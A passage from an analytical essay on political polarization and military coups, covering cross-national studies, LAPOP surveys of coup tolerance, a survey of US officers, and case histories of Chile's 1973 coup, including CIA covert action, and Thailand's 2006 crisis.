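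Kaftan and Bormann's explanation for the high end resembles Kinney's. When two distant camps compete, the loser may face a government that wants to remake society, so both sides become willing to break the rules to prevent that. With more parties, an extreme party usually can't govern alone and each election decides less. This contradicts Giovanni Sartori's classic theory that polarization was most dangerous when there were many parties. Kaftan and Bormann tested his theory on the same period he had based it on.

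When polarization is low, voters can't tell the parties apart or have no real opposition to vote for, so politicians can collude without being punished. The evidence for this depends heavily on Greece in 1935. After an attempted coup, Panagis Tsaldaris's government made it much harder for the opposition to compete, and he and his allies won all but 13 of the 300 seats. Factions within his coalition then overthrew him. Without this election, the curve for all countries together is no longer statistically significant, but the version that accounts for the number of parties still is.

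The study is better evidence about democracy than about coups, because its democracy score falls whether soldiers seize parliament or an elected government abolishes it. In Germany, Hitler was appointed chancellor and then destroyed democracy without a coup. The Greek coup, which Kaftan and Bormann describe in most detail, followed an election with very low polarization. They also measure polarization as policy distance, which isn't quite the same as finding a rival's rule intolerable.

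They checked whether failing democracy might cause polarization instead. When they repeated the analysis with democracy scores from the election year and the year before, the relationship almost disappeared, which suggests that polarization came first. They don't claim to prove that polarization caused the decline.

### Coups and elected leaders

There is little direct evidence that polarization raises the risk of a military coup. Recent cross-national research mostly measures the decline of democracy as a whole, and members of elected governments now cause most of that decline. Kelemen and Knutsen (2026), in *State Institutions at the Forefront of Democratic Resilience*, contrast this pattern with the 1960s and 1970s, when coups were a much more common way for democracies to end.

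*Political Polarization, Incumbents' Personalist Ambitions, and Democratic Backsliding* (2026) links higher polarization to lower levels of democracy across countries, particularly where the incumbent wants to concentrate power in his own hands. The proposed reason is that polarized citizens are more willing to endorse personal rule. This study doesn't isolate coups either.

Polarization helps an elected leader who breaks the rules, because his supporters would rather tolerate this than see the other side win. It can both help and hinder a coup plotter, because one camp may welcome the soldiers, but the other has strong reasons to resist them, and the officers themselves may be divided.

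Power grabs by elected leaders can also lead to coups. An opposition that keeps losing elections while the government weakens the courts and the press is in much the same position as Kinney's politicians, and may look for an unconstitutional way to remove the leader. Brookings notes that elected leaders who dismantle democracy often rely on the army too. In a polarized country, both camps may therefore want soldiers on their side. This may well raise the risk of a coup, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

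### Public tolerance of coups

If mass polarization matters, it might show up in what people say about coups. The best-known figures come from the AmericasBarometer, a survey run by Vanderbilt University's LAPOP Lab. Its interviewers tell respondents that some people think a coup by "the military of this country" would be justified under some circumstances, then ask whether one would be justified "when there is a lot of crime" or "when there is a lot of corruption".

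In May 2017, 23.3 percent of Americans said a military coup would be justified when crime is high, and 27.7 percent said the same about corruption, according to *Should We Be Alarmed* (Zechmeister 2018). These figures were low for the region. In Jamaica, the most tolerant country, they were 59.3 and 53.2 percent. The American figures had also fallen since 2010, when they were 31.7 and 36.2 percent. American partisans became more hostile to each other during those years, so in the United States, at least, tolerance of coups fell while mass polarization rose.

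People may have misunderstood the question. Perhaps they thought of American troops intervening abroad, or didn't know what a coup was. In 2013 LAPOP tested this by randomly giving each of 996 Americans recruited online one of four versions of the question. The table shows the percentage who said a coup would be justified.

| Wording | High unemployment | A lot of crime | A lot of corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
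| Standard question | 4.7 | 20.0 | 45.5 |
| Adds that the coup is against the US government | 4.3 | 19.2 | 51.5 |
| Adds that it means removing the president by force | 4.2 | 12.3 | 49.2 |
| Adds both | 6.3 | 17.4 | 50.0 |

Of the nine changes from the standard question, only the fall from 20 to 12.3 percent for crime was statistically significant. With nine comparisons, at least one would probably look significant by luck about a third of the time, and the effect wasn't significant when the question included both clarifications. Zechmeister concludes that people understand the question, which seems right.

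People's answers depended far more on the circumstance than on the clarification. Hardly anyone thought unemployment justified a coup, while about half thought corruption did. LAPOP didn't define "a lot", and Zechmeister suspects people imagined a government too corrupt to function or a serious threat to their own safety. Few Americans felt they were living through anything like that. Only 13.1 percent of those surveyed in 2017 felt unsafe in their own neighborhood.

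Later figures vary as widely. LAPOP's *Tolerance for Military Coups, 2021* (2021) reported that 20.4 percent of respondents in Uruguay and 52.5 percent in Peru would justify a coup over corruption. LAPOP also asks about threats from elected leaders. In its *AmericasBarometer 2025/26 Master Questionnaire* (2025), half the respondents are asked whether "very difficult times" would justify a president or prime minister in closing the legislature, and the other half are asked about dissolving the highest court.

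### From tolerance to action

These numbers are a poor guide to whether a coup will happen. In 2016/17, 44.2 percent of Canadians said that a coup would be justified if there was a lot of corruption, compared with 35.8 percent of Hondurans and 30.6 percent of Venezuelans, though nobody thinks Canada was the most likely of the three to have one. Jamaica, which had the highest tolerance for coups in the region, scores relatively high on electoral democracy (Lupu, Rodríguez and colleagues 2024, *2023 Pulse of Democracy*).

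People can think a coup would be justified in some imagined crisis without wanting one now. News reports often miss this distinction. InSight Crime, citing the AmericasBarometer, reported that nearly 40 percent of people in the Americas "would support" a coup to tackle crime or corruption, but LAPOP had asked whether a coup would be justified.

A poll about a current dispute can give a very different impression. OCTA Research interviewed 1,200 adults in the Philippines in September 2025, as political tension rose. BusinessWorld's *Most Filipinos against military coups, says OCTA poll* (2025) reported that 5 percent supported a military coup and about 70 percent opposed the army intervening in political disputes. The countries differ as well as the questions, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the wording. But a poll like this one is better evidence of whether a public is asking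 for a coup.

People's answers about democracy in general aren't much more reliable. Noam Lupu reports in *Support for Democracy—but also Strongmen—Is Rising in Latin America* (Americas Quarterly, 2026) that 65 percent of Latin Americans now think democracy is better than any other form of government, up six points since 2023. But their answers to that question had virtually no correlation with their views on seven core democratic norms. Many people who say they support democracy want an elected president who can act without obstacles.

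Stated attitudes may still matter indirectly, because a politician may be less inclined to approach officers if he expects the public to reject the result. *Support for Coups in the Americas* (Cassell, Booth and Seligson, 2018) covered 21 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean between 2004 and 2014. It found that people's democratic attitudes had a substantial effect on their support for coups, while national wealth had only a weak one. Cassell and colleagues think that the values of elites and the public have changed together, and that this has helped democracies to last. But the study explained what people told interviewers, rather than whether a coup took place.

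Civilians can also support a coup without wanting military rule. Africa had eleven coups between 2020 and 2025, and crowds often welcomed the soldiers. Yekple and Mitkov (2026) argue in *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* that these publics wanted generals to remove bad leaders and then return to the barracks.

### What officers think

Soldiers have to agree to any intervention that civilians want. To compare the two groups, political scientists in 2022 gave the same two scenarios to about 800 American voters and 137 mid-career American officers studying at the US Naval War College.

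One scenario describes supporters of the losing candidate in the 2028 presidential election surrounding the Wisconsin State Capitol to stop officials from certifying the vote. The other describes a week of violent unrest in Pittsburgh after a police officer shoots someone at a protest about a statue. The researchers randomly varied whether the protesters were Democrats or Republicans, then asked whether people would support the president sending in a unit of the 101st Airborne Division with the governor's permission.

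Most voters supported using troops, 61 percent at the Capitol and 72 percent in Pittsburgh. The researchers had expected more support for using troops against the other party, but found little sign of it. At the Capitol, support was 64 percent when the protesters were from the other party and 60 percent when they were from the voter's own. In Pittsburgh it was 73 percent either way. More than 90 percent of voters could correctly name the protesters' party, so they hadn't simply overlooked it. Mass polarization in the United States was high by then, but it doesn't seem to have made people want to use soldiers against their opponents.

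Across the two scenarios, 23 percent of the officers supported sending troops, compared with 67 percent of voters. The officers weren't more relaxed about disorder, since 64 percent of them were willing to give the police military-style weapons, compared with 53 percent of voters. But only 6 percent wanted the governor to call on armed volunteers, compared with 37 percent of voters. The officers seem to have thought that keeping order was a job for the police. Almost all of them also thought military leaders shouldn't go to the press when civilian leaders ignore their advice, whereas many voters were comfortable with them doing so.

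Some officers wrongly believed that the law forbids any use of troops against domestic unrest. The researchers doubt that this explains the gap, because veterans, who would have learned similar things about the law, were about as supportive of sending troops as other civilians. Among serving officers, those with more than twenty years' service were the most opposed. In the Capitol scenario, 13 percent of them supported sending troops, compared with 28 percent of officers with less service. In the Pittsburgh scenario, the figures were 18 and 33 percent. The researchers conclude that officers come to accept a professional norm against involvement in domestic politics over a long career, and that those who don't are more likely to leave or miss promotion.

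This evidence is limited because only about a fifth of the students invited at the college took part, and officers may have given the answers they thought officers were supposed to give, even though the survey was anonymous. The scenarios also described lawful deployments, not coups, and an officer who dislikes a lawful deployment would presumably still obey the order. Someone who objects to a lawful role in domestic politics would probably object even more to an illegal one, but the survey didn't measure this.

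If the researchers are right about where the norm comes from, an outsider looking for help with a coup in the United States would face the strongest objections from senior officers, whose cooperation would be especially valuable. Hawrani had an easier task because he found followers at a military academy, among men at the start of their careers, in an army that had never done much to teach its officers to stay out of politics.

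## Chile, 1970 to 1973

Chilean officers had a stronger tradition of staying out of politics than officers in most neighboring countries. Constitutional rule had been unbroken since 1932, and Chile had no custom like Brazil's of calling in the army to settle political disputes. By 1973 the constitution required the armed forces to be "obedient and non-deliberating", so officers were not supposed to take political positions. On September 11 of that year they overthrew the elected president, Salvador Allende, and General Augusto Pinochet then ruled until 1990.

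In *El agitado mes de agosto de 1973* (2023), the general and military historian Roberto Arancibia Clavel reports another general's account of the army's doctrine, which required officers to respect the legal government unless the powers of the state themselves abandoned legality. In that case the armed forces were free to act, because they owed their loyalty to the nation rather than to the state. A civilian who wanted a coup could therefore appeal to officers' existing principles by convincing them that the government had broken the law first.

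### The killing of General Schneider

Allende, a Socialist whose Popular Unity coalition included the Communists, came first in the presidential election of September 4, 1970, with 36.3 percent of the vote. The conservative Jorge Alessandri won 34.9 percent. Since nobody had a majority, Congress had to choose between them on October 24.

Without waiting for the result, President Nixon ordered the CIA on September 15 to help organize a military coup that would keep Allende out of office, and to hide this from the State Department, the Defense Department and the US ambassador. Between October 5 and 20, the CIA made 21 contacts with key military and police officers in Chile, and promised strong American support to those inclined to stage a coup. The main account of these events is *Covert Action in Chile 1963-1973* (1975), a staff report for the Church Committee, which investigated US intelligence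 agencies for the Senate.

General René Schneider, the army's commander, was an obstacle to a coup because he insisted on respecting the constitution. Every group of plotters planned to start by abducting him. The CIA gave three guns and some tear gas to one group, which later returned the guns, apparently unused. On October 22, an apparently different group tried to kidnap Schneider and fatally shot him when he resisted. The CIA had been in touch with these men too, but had withdrawn its support for their plan a week earlier. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, reports that the CIA later paid the killers $35,000 in "hush money" to help them flee, and withheld the records of the payment from the committee.

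The plot collapsed, and two days after the shooting Congress elected Allende with the votes of the centrist Christian Democrats, who had first made him accept a list of constitutional guarantees. General Carlos Prats, who shared Schneider's view of the army's role, took command of it. The first attempt by outsiders to recruit Chilean officers had probably made a coup harder. Samuel Hart, a US diplomat in Santiago at the time, said in an oral history published by ADST that Allende stayed in power as long as he did because of the bungled kidnapping. Hart's memory for dates is poor, but his account is consistent with that of the Socialist leader Carlos Altamirano, who credited Prats with preventing a coup while he commanded the army.

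### Women, truckers and generals in the cabinet

On December 1, 1971, more than five thousand women marched through Santiago against the government in the March of the Empty Pots. The historian Margaret Power interviewed many of the movement's leaders for *Right-Wing Women in Chile*, published in Spanish as *La mujer de derecha* (2008).

A few weeks after the march, some of these leaders founded Poder Femenino, or Feminine Power, to coordinate protests. One of them, Elena Larraín, asked the president of each opposition party for two delegates, then made a similar request to the *gremios*, the associations of truck owners, shopkeepers and professionals. The resulting council of about twenty members could send a decision to hundreds of women within hours through a chain of telephone calls. This worked because the members were mostly well off and had telephones, cars and servants.

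The group said it was apolitical, and its members described themselves as mothers defending their homes. Power doubts that the group was as independent of the parties as its members claimed. Larraín met weekly with Jorge Alessandri and Jaime Guzmán, the chief thinker of the gremio movement, to discuss tactics. Silvia Alessandri, a deputy for the conservative National Party who worked with the group, sat on the Chamber's defense committee and in that role often discussed politics with army officers. Male politicians insisted to Power that the women had organized everything themselves, although the National Party's vice president had helped plan the 1971 march.

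Power thinks traditional ideas about men and women were central to the group's success. Its members complained that men were too passive, and that women had to take to the streets because men weren't doing their duty. They wanted to shame men into acting, not replace them in politics. They could direct the same reproach at officers.

Truck owners went on strike in October 1972, and Poder Femenino collected food for them door to door. The far-right paramilitary group Patria y Libertad reportedly scattered three-pronged tacks on the highways. The strike ended with officers entering Allende's cabinet, according to the document collection Archivo Chile. Prats took the post of interior minister, the most powerful in the cabinet.

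Allende wanted the officers in his cabinet to restore order and reassure his opponents, but holding ministries meant their fellow officers could blame them for what the government did. The government also used troops to guard essential services and oversee the distribution of scarce food during strikes. Arancibia Clavel thinks this drew the armed forces into the conflict against their will, which seems right. By relying on the military in this way, Allende, like his opponents, had accepted that generals could help settle a political crisis.

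The congressional elections of March 1973 might have resolved the dispute but did not. Popular Unity won 43.9 percent of the vote, according to Elgueta's *La coartada política del golpismo*, an essay from the Chilean left. This was well above Allende's share in 1970 but still a minority. The opposition won a majority, but not the two thirds of the Senate it needed to remove Allende, whose term ran until 1976. Winning two thirds was close to impossible because only some Senate seats were up for election at a time.

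Kinney gives two conditions for politicians turning to soldiers: they find their rivals intolerable, and they have no prospect of beating them in a fair election. Both conditions were now largely present. The opposition could well have won in 1976, but many of its members believed that Allende was building a dictatorship and that a free election might never come.

### The revolt of June 29

On June 29, 1973, Lieutenant Colonel Roberto Souper drove a column of tanks to the presidential palace and demanded the government's surrender. He thought the rest of the armed forces supported him, but none of them joined. Prats confronted him in person, and after three or four hours, by Hart's account, the tanks left for their barracks.

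Souper had guessed wrong about his colleagues. Many officers disliked the government, but they had no reason to think that everyone else would act against it that day.

Patria y Libertad claimed responsibility for the revolt two weeks later. The larger opposition parties dissociated themselves from it. In the Senate debate on the day of the revolt, recorded in the Senado de Chile's *Sesión en 29 de junio de 1973* (1973), the Christian Democrats rejected any action outside constitutional and democratic methods.

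The revolt also led the army to update its plans for internal security. Pinochet, then chief of staff, went to the War Academy and assigned the work to a small group of students, under an official order dated July 16. Jorge Ballerino, one of the students, said in 1996 that they were really preparing the September coup. The students were told they were planning against large-scale subversion, and the rest of the academy heard that the transport strikes had made new plans necessary. The strikes thus gave officers an innocent reason to plan how to occupy Santiago, much like the crisis meetings that Koehler and Albrecht describe.

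### August 1973

Both sides were now courting the armed forces. On August 7 the navy announced that it had uncovered a subversive network of sailors who had been meeting Altamirano and Óscar Garretón, the leader of a small party in Allende's coalition. Garretón later said that the sailors had come to warn him that naval officers were planning a coup, and had proposed seizing the ships first. He added that politicians of every kind were meeting daily with sailors of every rank. The sailors wanted to protect an elected government, but their officers saw politicians encouraging a mutiny. Hart thought this was probably what finally led the military to act.

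The Christian Democrats also had contacts in the navy. Admiral Arturo Troncoso recalled that one of their senators, Juan Hamilton, came to a meeting at Troncoso's house in Viña del Mar wearing a mustache because he was in hiding. According to Troncoso, Hamilton said that his party supported a military movement if it was very brief and led to elections, with power passing to Eduardo Frei, the Christian Democrat who had preceded Allende as president and now presided over the Senate. Troncoso answered that the officers would set the conditions. He told Hamilton that they would close Congress first, but that Hamilton would keep his life and his law practice.

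If this account is accurate, Hamilton was asking for a short intervention of the kind Brazilians had expected in 1964, and learned in advance that he wouldn't get it. The only source is an interview Admiral Troncoso gave long afterward, and he may have made his own side sound more candid than it was. He also recalled Hamilton saying that Patricio Aylwin, the party's president, was the only person still trying to arrange a settlement.

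On August 8, Prats told his generals that the commanders of the army, navy and air force and the head of the national police would join a new cabinet. Some generals were dismayed because they had hoped for the Christian Democrats' version, in which officers would hold between half and two thirds of the ministries. Prats replied that this would amount to a coup, since it would leave the president powerless. The four took office on August 9, with Prats at defense, Admiral Raúl Montero at finance, General César Ruiz of the air force at public works and transport, and General José María Sepúlveda of the police at lands. Pinochet, Admiral José Toribio Merino and General Gustavo Leigh, the deputies of the three military commanders, became acting commanders of their services. They led the coup a month later.

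**August 17 to 20.** As minister, Ruiz was responsible for handling a second truckers' strike, which had begun in July. He resigned from the ministry after eight days because Allende wouldn't give him the powers he wanted. Allende then insisted that he give up command of the air force too. Ruiz at first refused, and airmen confined themselves to their bases in protest. On Sunday, August 19, Guzmán tried to persuade Ruiz to keep his command. The next day more than 120 air force officers met Ruiz and Leigh at El Bosque air base and, after a long argument, accepted Leigh as commander. Tribuna (1973), a fiercely anti-Allende newspaper, reported that thousands of airmen's wives had gathered outside the defense ministry to demand Ruiz's return.

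On August 21, Prats was at home with the flu. At about five in the afternoon, some three hundred women gathered outside with a letter for his wife, and the crowd soon grew to more than 1,500. It included the wives of several generals and other officers. The officers' wives wrote that their husbands could no longer wear their uniforms without being insulted, and asked Prats's wife to pass on their plea. A captain in uniform shouted that Prats was a traitor. Riot police fired tear gas at the women, four of whom were married to serving generals, according to *Chile: The Balanced View*, a collection of articles that defends the coup.

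Officers could not openly oppose their commander without breaking discipline, but their wives could. Prats's daughter told La Región Hoy that he had watched the wives with disappointment, because their husbands had never clearly told him they disagreed with him.

Prats offered to forget the incident the women had caused if his generals would publicly declare their solidarity with him. Most of them refused, and their refusal, more than the incident itself, ended his career. Until he asked, a general who wanted Prats gone could only guess how many others did, but the public answers let all of them find out.

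**August 22 to 24.** On August 22 the Chamber of Deputies voted 81 to 47 to declare that the government had gravely broken the constitution. Prats resigned as minister and commander on August 23, and two generals who supported him also left. Allende appointed Pinochet to replace Prats. Pinochet asked all the army's generals to resign, but several whom Prats had regarded as coup plotters declined and stayed in contact with the officers who commanded troops.

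### What the deputies asked for

The resolution began as a National Party draft. Claudio Orrego, the Christian Democratic deputy who presented it, described its origins in a 1980 letter. Economía y Sociedad reproduced the letter; the magazine belongs to José Piñera, who was a minister under Pinochet and translated the resolution into English. Orrego wrote that Aylwin had asked him for a text and told him to talk to Hamilton, who knew that the National Party already had one. Orrego revised that draft, and Aylwin then rewrote its conclusions. All the Christian Democratic deputies voted for the resolution, less than three years after their party's votes had made Allende president.

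Orrego's letter doesn't list Aylwin's changes, but the debate suggests that the Christian Democrats wanted to avoid declaring Allende's hold on office illegitimate. Hermógenes Pérez de Arce, a National Party deputy, argued that Allende's violations had made it so. The final text contains no such declaration and doesn't call for Allende's removal.

The Chamber of Deputies (1973) accused the government of seeking absolute power in order to create a totalitarian system, ignoring court rulings, using decrees to bypass Congress and tolerating torture. It also accused the government of supporting more than 1,500 illegal farm seizures and protecting armed groups that were heading for a confrontation with the armed forces.

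The deputies then addressed their conclusions to the president, the ministers and members of the armed forces and police. They told the ministers that it was "their duty to put an immediate end" to these violations. They said the military ministers' presence in the cabinet would serve the country if they did so, but that otherwise they would compromise the professional character of their institutions. The Chamber sent the text to Allende and to the four ministries that officers held.

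In literal terms, the deputies were asking members of the cabinet to make the cabinet obey the law. But the ministers had no obvious legal way to do this against the president's wishes, and the four officers who had joined the cabinet on August 9 commanded the army, navy, air force and police.

Allende replied on August 24 that asking the armed forces to carry out government functions outside the president's authority meant promoting a coup. He also wrote that the rule of law could be fully realized only as the inequalities of capitalist society were overcome. His opponents took this as an admission that he would obey the law only when it suited him.

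They could also point to the Supreme Court, which in May had unanimously protested that officials were obstructing the execution of court orders and had warned of a breakdown of legality. According to Economía y Sociedad, Allende answered that in a revolutionary period the government could decide whether to carry out a judgment. The magazine argues that a president who kept the support of a third of the senators could violate the constitution for as long as he liked, so the deputies had to look elsewhere for someone to defend it. *A 50 años del 11 de Septiembre* (Peña Torres, 2023) likewise argues that the legal order had been breaking down long before the vote.

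The complaint about the courts was serious, but that did not by itself entitle a majority in one chamber to decide the matter and ask generals to enforce its decision. Politicians on the government side told Mediabanco in 2023 that the resolution had no legal effect, and that the opposition had turned to it because they lacked the votes to remove Allende.

Economía y Sociedad largely agrees about the motive. It concedes that Allende was right to say the majority wanted to remove him without formally impeaching him, and it says that the final article, in the indirect language of Latin American politics, was a call for the armed forces to remove the government. Some Christian Democrats may have hoped only to frighten Allende into a compromise. But they knew about the June revolt and the navy's anger, and it is hard to believe they didn't see how officers would read the text.

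The resolution matched the exception in the army's doctrine almost exactly. Officers had been saying that they could act if the powers of the state abandoned legality, and the Chamber had now declared that one of them had. After the coup the junta repeatedly cited the resolution as a direct justification, including in its *White Book*, according to Revista de la Universidad's *El partido demócrata cristiano chileno antes y después del 11 de septiembre* (1974). The resolution is still disputed. In August 2023 the Chamber voted 50 to 42 to have it read aloud, and the session descended into shouting, El Mercurio de Antofagasta reported.

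### What the United States paid for

From 1963 to 1973 the CIA spent about $8 million on election propaganda and support for Chilean political parties, $4.3 million on the mass media, and $900,000 on unions, students, women's groups and private organizations. It spent less than $200,000 to promote a coup. The Church Committee puts total spending on covert action from 1970 to 1973 at about $7 million in one place and $8 million in another. The money bought more than these figures suggest, because dollars on the Chilean black market often fetched five times the official rate.

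The table gives the main sums for the Allende period, including the weeks before he took office. The 40 Committee was the group of senior US officials that approved covert operations.

| Recipient | Amount | What the Church Committee found |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition parties, 1971–73 | Nearly $4 million | The 40 Committee authorized it, mostly for the Christian Democrats |
| *El Mercurio*, the largest newspaper | $1.5 million | The CIA spent it to keep the paper going |
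| Business associations and an opposition umbrella group, 1972 | $124,000 | The 40 Committee authorized it; the CIA testified that $100,000 of it went on election work |
| Parties and private groups, August 20, 1973 | $1 million | The 40 Committee approved it on conditions; no private group received any before the coup |
| Patria y Libertad, 1970–71 | About $45,000 | The CIA paid it through third parties |
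| Strikers, 1972 | $2,800 | A private group that the CIA funded passed it on, against the CIA's rules |

The evidence about the strikers is easy to overstate. Aravena (2023), in *Los 22 días que sacudieron a Chile*, writes that on August 20 the 40 Committee approved $1 million for the opposition parties and the striking transport and commerce associations. The committee's approval required the ambassador and the State Department to agree before any money was paid, and the private groups had received nothing when the coup came three weeks later. The CIA's station in Santiago also failed to get approval for a separate proposal to give the strikers $25,000.

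The $2,800 is the only documented payment to strikers. The CIA rebuked the group that had passed it on, then gave that group more money the following month. But the strikes lasted far longer than union funds could have paid for, and several groups that received CIA money actively supported the strikers. Some of the much larger sums given to the parties may also have reached the strikers, though the committee could not establish whether they did.

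Larraín denied that Poder Femenino ever took CIA money. The committee lists an unnamed women's group among those the CIA supported, but this isn't enough to show she was wrong.

The US government also put pressure on Chile's economy. US bilateral aid fell from $35 million in 1969 to $1.5 million in 1971, and short-term American commercial credit dropped from around $300 million to around $30 million, which left Chile short of spare parts for its trucks and buses. But the Chilean armed forces' orders for American equipment rose from $6.2 million in 1972 to $15 million in 1973, and more of their personnel trained in Panama.

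The committee found no hard evidence that the United States directly assisted the coup of September 11, 1973. But it found that the CIA received almost daily reports of plotting from September 1971, and that by January 1972 the agency was in contact, through an intermediary, with the leader of the group it considered most likely to succeed. In December 1971 the CIA gave a Chilean officer a packet that included a forged letter, as part of a plan to alarm the army about Cuban influence. The CIA also compiled lists of people to arrest in a coup, though it told the committee that it had never handed them over. Chilean officers who remembered 1970 would have had little doubt that Washington would welcome a successful coup.

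The committee worked with incomplete records. The White House withheld notes of a meeting held three days after Allende's inauguration, at which Nixon said that if there was a way to bring Allende down, "we should do it". Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, hid the transcripts of his telephone calls, which the National Security Archive thinks would have revealed him as the chief architect of the policy. The notes and transcripts strengthen the evidence about what Washington wanted, but they don't show who paid the strikers, and the Archive doesn't present them as proof of direct US help with the coup in September 1973.

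It is also hard to say how much the money achieved. A CIA memorandum credited *El Mercurio* and other media the agency funded with an important role in setting the stage for the coup, but the people who wrote it wanted the project renewed and so had reason to praise it.

### Whether the officers needed asking

Officers were plotting long before August 1973, which is the strongest reason to discount all this civilian activity. By late 1972 even Allende accepted that a coup was a serious possibility, according to *The Battle for Chile*, a book chapter about his daughter Beatriz. The CIA was already reporting plotting a year before that.

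By the winter of 1973, some commanders were making detailed preparations for a coup without waiting for the Chamber to vote. General Washington Carrasco, who commanded the army in Concepción, borrowed a helicopter and toured his garrisons on the pretext of updating the official plans. He discussed the real plans with the officers, let them speak freely over dinner, and concluded that they all opposed the government. He also ran two war games. In the far south, General Manuel Torres de la Cruz planned a local uprising to trigger uprisings in other regions, and coordinated it with the navy and air force.

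Much of this evidence comes from interviews and memoirs recorded after the coup. Officers who had helped to overthrow Allende, especially Pinochet, had reason to exaggerate how early they had joined. But Carrasco and Torres describe similar preparations in different regions, and the CIA was receiving reports of coup planning at the time. Preparations for a coup were very likely well advanced by August 22.

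Civilian pressure still helped bring about the coup. Officers had plotted for about two years without acting, and as late as the spring of 1973 US officials saw little chance of a successful coup. The strikes gave planners cover and drew soldiers into politics, and the demonstration at Prats's house led to the removal of the general most able to split the army. The planners were also in touch with civilians. Arancibia Clavel cites an admiral's recollection that by August navy captains, army colonels and air force colonels were in close contact with each other and with leaders of the gremios.

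The resolution probably mattered less to the decision to stage the coup than to what came afterward. It passed only twenty days before the coup, and a similar coup would probably have happened without it. It mainly reassured hesitant officers and gave the junta something to show the public. Elgueta calls it an alibi, which fits the timing better than the idea that the armed forces were answering a request.

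### What happened to Congress and the parties

Christian Democratic Party officials issued a statement on September 12 that foreign observers took as approval of the coup. Civilians working with the CIA also helped the junta prepare the *White Book* and an economic plan.

The parties whose deputies had voted for the resolution got no share of power. The junta put Congress into indefinite recess, as Troncoso says he had told Hamilton it would, and postponed elections indefinitely. Frei did not return to the presidency. The junta outlawed the parties of Allende's coalition and imprisoned many of his supporters. Prats went into exile in Argentina, where a car bomb killed him in 1974.

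The junta at first placed the Christian Democratic and National parties in "recess" rather than banning them outright. They could manage their internal affairs but could not take part in politics.

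## Thailand, 2006 and 2014

Thailand's army overthrew elected governments in September 2006 and May 2014, each time after months of mass protest in Bangkok. Thaksin Shinawatra, a telecommunications billionaire, led the first government. His sister Yingluck led the second until a court removed her two weeks before the coup. Chile's opposition had controlled Congress and could appeal to the generals through it, but Thaksin's opponents kept losing elections. They needed some other authority that could overrule parliament, and they tried the king first.

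### An opposition that could not win

Thaksin's party, Thai Rak Thai, won a landslide in 2001 and a bigger one in 2005, when it took 377 of the 500 seats in the lower house. The Democrats, the main opposition party, won 96. Panduprasert (2019), in *The Military and Democratic Backsliding in Thailand*, notes that this was too few even to force a no-confidence debate on a minister.

Thaksin's most reliable voters were poor people in the North and Northeast, who had reason to feel neglected before his government gave them universal health care, village investment funds and cheap loans. According to International Crisis Group's *A Coup Ordained?* (2014), average incomes in the two regions were about 40 percent of Bangkok's in 2011, and the capital received 72 percent of public spending but had only 17 percent of the population.

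His opponents had serious complaints too. Thaksin co-opted the agencies that were supposed to check him, intimidated critical media and launched a "war on drugs" in which thousands of people were killed or injured. He answered critics by pointing to his majority, and once called democracy "just a tool, not our goal". Many people in Bangkok also thought he was buying rural votes with their taxes.

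This division was less neat than it may sound. Thai Rak Thai won 32 of Bangkok's 37 seats in 2005, so a large part of the urban middle class must have turned against Thaksin after that election. The old elite of the palace, army and bureaucracy already had reason to fear him, and the two groups joined forces.

The International Crisis Group describes an ordinary struggle for power between Thaksin's allies and the old elite, which overlapped with a conflict over where authority comes from. Thaksin's side thought it came from votes, while many royalists thought it came from a traditional hierarchy headed by the king, in which politicians were at best hired managers. A royalist could therefore ask the palace to remove an elected prime minister and still believe he was defending the constitution.

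King Bhumibol had intervened in political crises before. After an uprising against military rule in 1973, he appointed a prime minister himself. In May 1992 troops killed 52 people protesting against another junta, and the king summoned the junta's leader and the protest leader for a televised reprimand, which ended the violence. In practice, he had acquired something like the "moderating power" that Brazilians attributed to their army.

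An appeal to the palace was also likely to reach the army. Thai officers regarded protecting the monarchy as their first duty. Prem Tinsulanonda, a retired general and former prime minister who headed the king's Privy Council, had great influence over military promotions. One of Thaksin's allies told Panduprasert that Prem had the final say on promotions even when Thaksin was at his strongest.

### Sondhi's campaign and Article 7

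Sondhi Limthongkul, the owner of a media group, had once called Thaksin the best prime minister Thailand had ever had. By early 2005 he had turned against Thaksin, after failing to win business privileges from the government. In September 2005 a state television channel canceled Sondhi's talk show, in which he had suggested that Thaksin was undermining the monarchy. Sondhi then held the show live, mostly in a Bangkok park, and promoted it through his own newspapers and websites.

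In November he called his campaign "a fight for the king". About 50,000 people came a week later, and about 80,000 on December 10. Some of Thaksin's other critics disliked the royalist theme but joined anyway, because nobody else had drawn such large crowds in years.

The campaign was flagging by the end of the year. Then in January 2006 Thaksin's family sold its company, Shin Corporation, to an investment firm owned by Singapore's government for about $1.9 billion, tax free. Sondhi held a large rally on February 4, and four days later 40 organizations formed the People's Alliance for Democracy (PAD). Its five leaders included Sondhi and a trade unionist, as well as Chamlong Srimuang, a former army officer who had led the 1992 protests against military rule.

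The PAD asked the king to dismiss Thaksin and appoint a new government. It relied on Article 7 of the 1997 constitution, which said that where no provision covered a case, it should be decided by the constitutional practice of a democratic system with the king as head of state. The argument had several steps:

- The crisis was one that the constitution's written rules didn't cover.
- Custom therefore had to settle it.
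- The appointment of 1973 showed that custom allowed the king to choose a prime minister.
- The people could petition him to do so, because of a traditional bond between king and people.

The first step was the weakest, because the constitution did have rules for replacing a prime minister, through parliament or an election. The PAD's difficulty was that Thaksin kept winning under those rules. Article 7 could apply only if they stopped working.

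Thaksin called an early election for April 2, 2006, and the opposition Democrats and two smaller parties boycotted it. A candidate without an opponent needed more than 20 percent of the vote to win, which many of Thaksin's candidates couldn't get in hostile areas. Nobody won in 38 constituencies, so parliament was incomplete. On April 4, after an audience with the king, Thaksin announced that he would step down, but he later decided to fight on.

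On April 25 the king rejected the petition. He told senior judges that Article 7 didn't allow him to make arbitrary decisions, and that a royally appointed prime minister would be undemocratic. He also denied that 1973 was a precedent, saying he had made that appointment under the law at the time. He asked the judges to find a solution. The Constitutional Court annulled the election, and the authorities planned another for October.

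Thailand now had a legal way out of the crisis, which the king had helped provide. But Thaksin would probably have won the October election, so the PAD kept demanding that he leave office.

### The coup of September 19, 2006

Senior officers had a separate quarrel with Thaksin over promotions. He had made his cousin army chief in 2003 and moved his former classmates from a military preparatory school into important posts. He told the US ambassador that he wanted them there to block a coup, not to keep him in power illegally. Many officers saw these appointments as an outsider meddling in the army's internal affairs.

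By 2006 the army chief was General Sonthi Boonyaratglin (not to be confused with Sondhi, the media owner), who had obtained the post with Prem's help. Before the April election, Thaksin asked him to support a state of emergency against the PAD. Sonthi refused because he thought the government would blame the army for any violence. He told journalists that the protests were peaceful and lawful.

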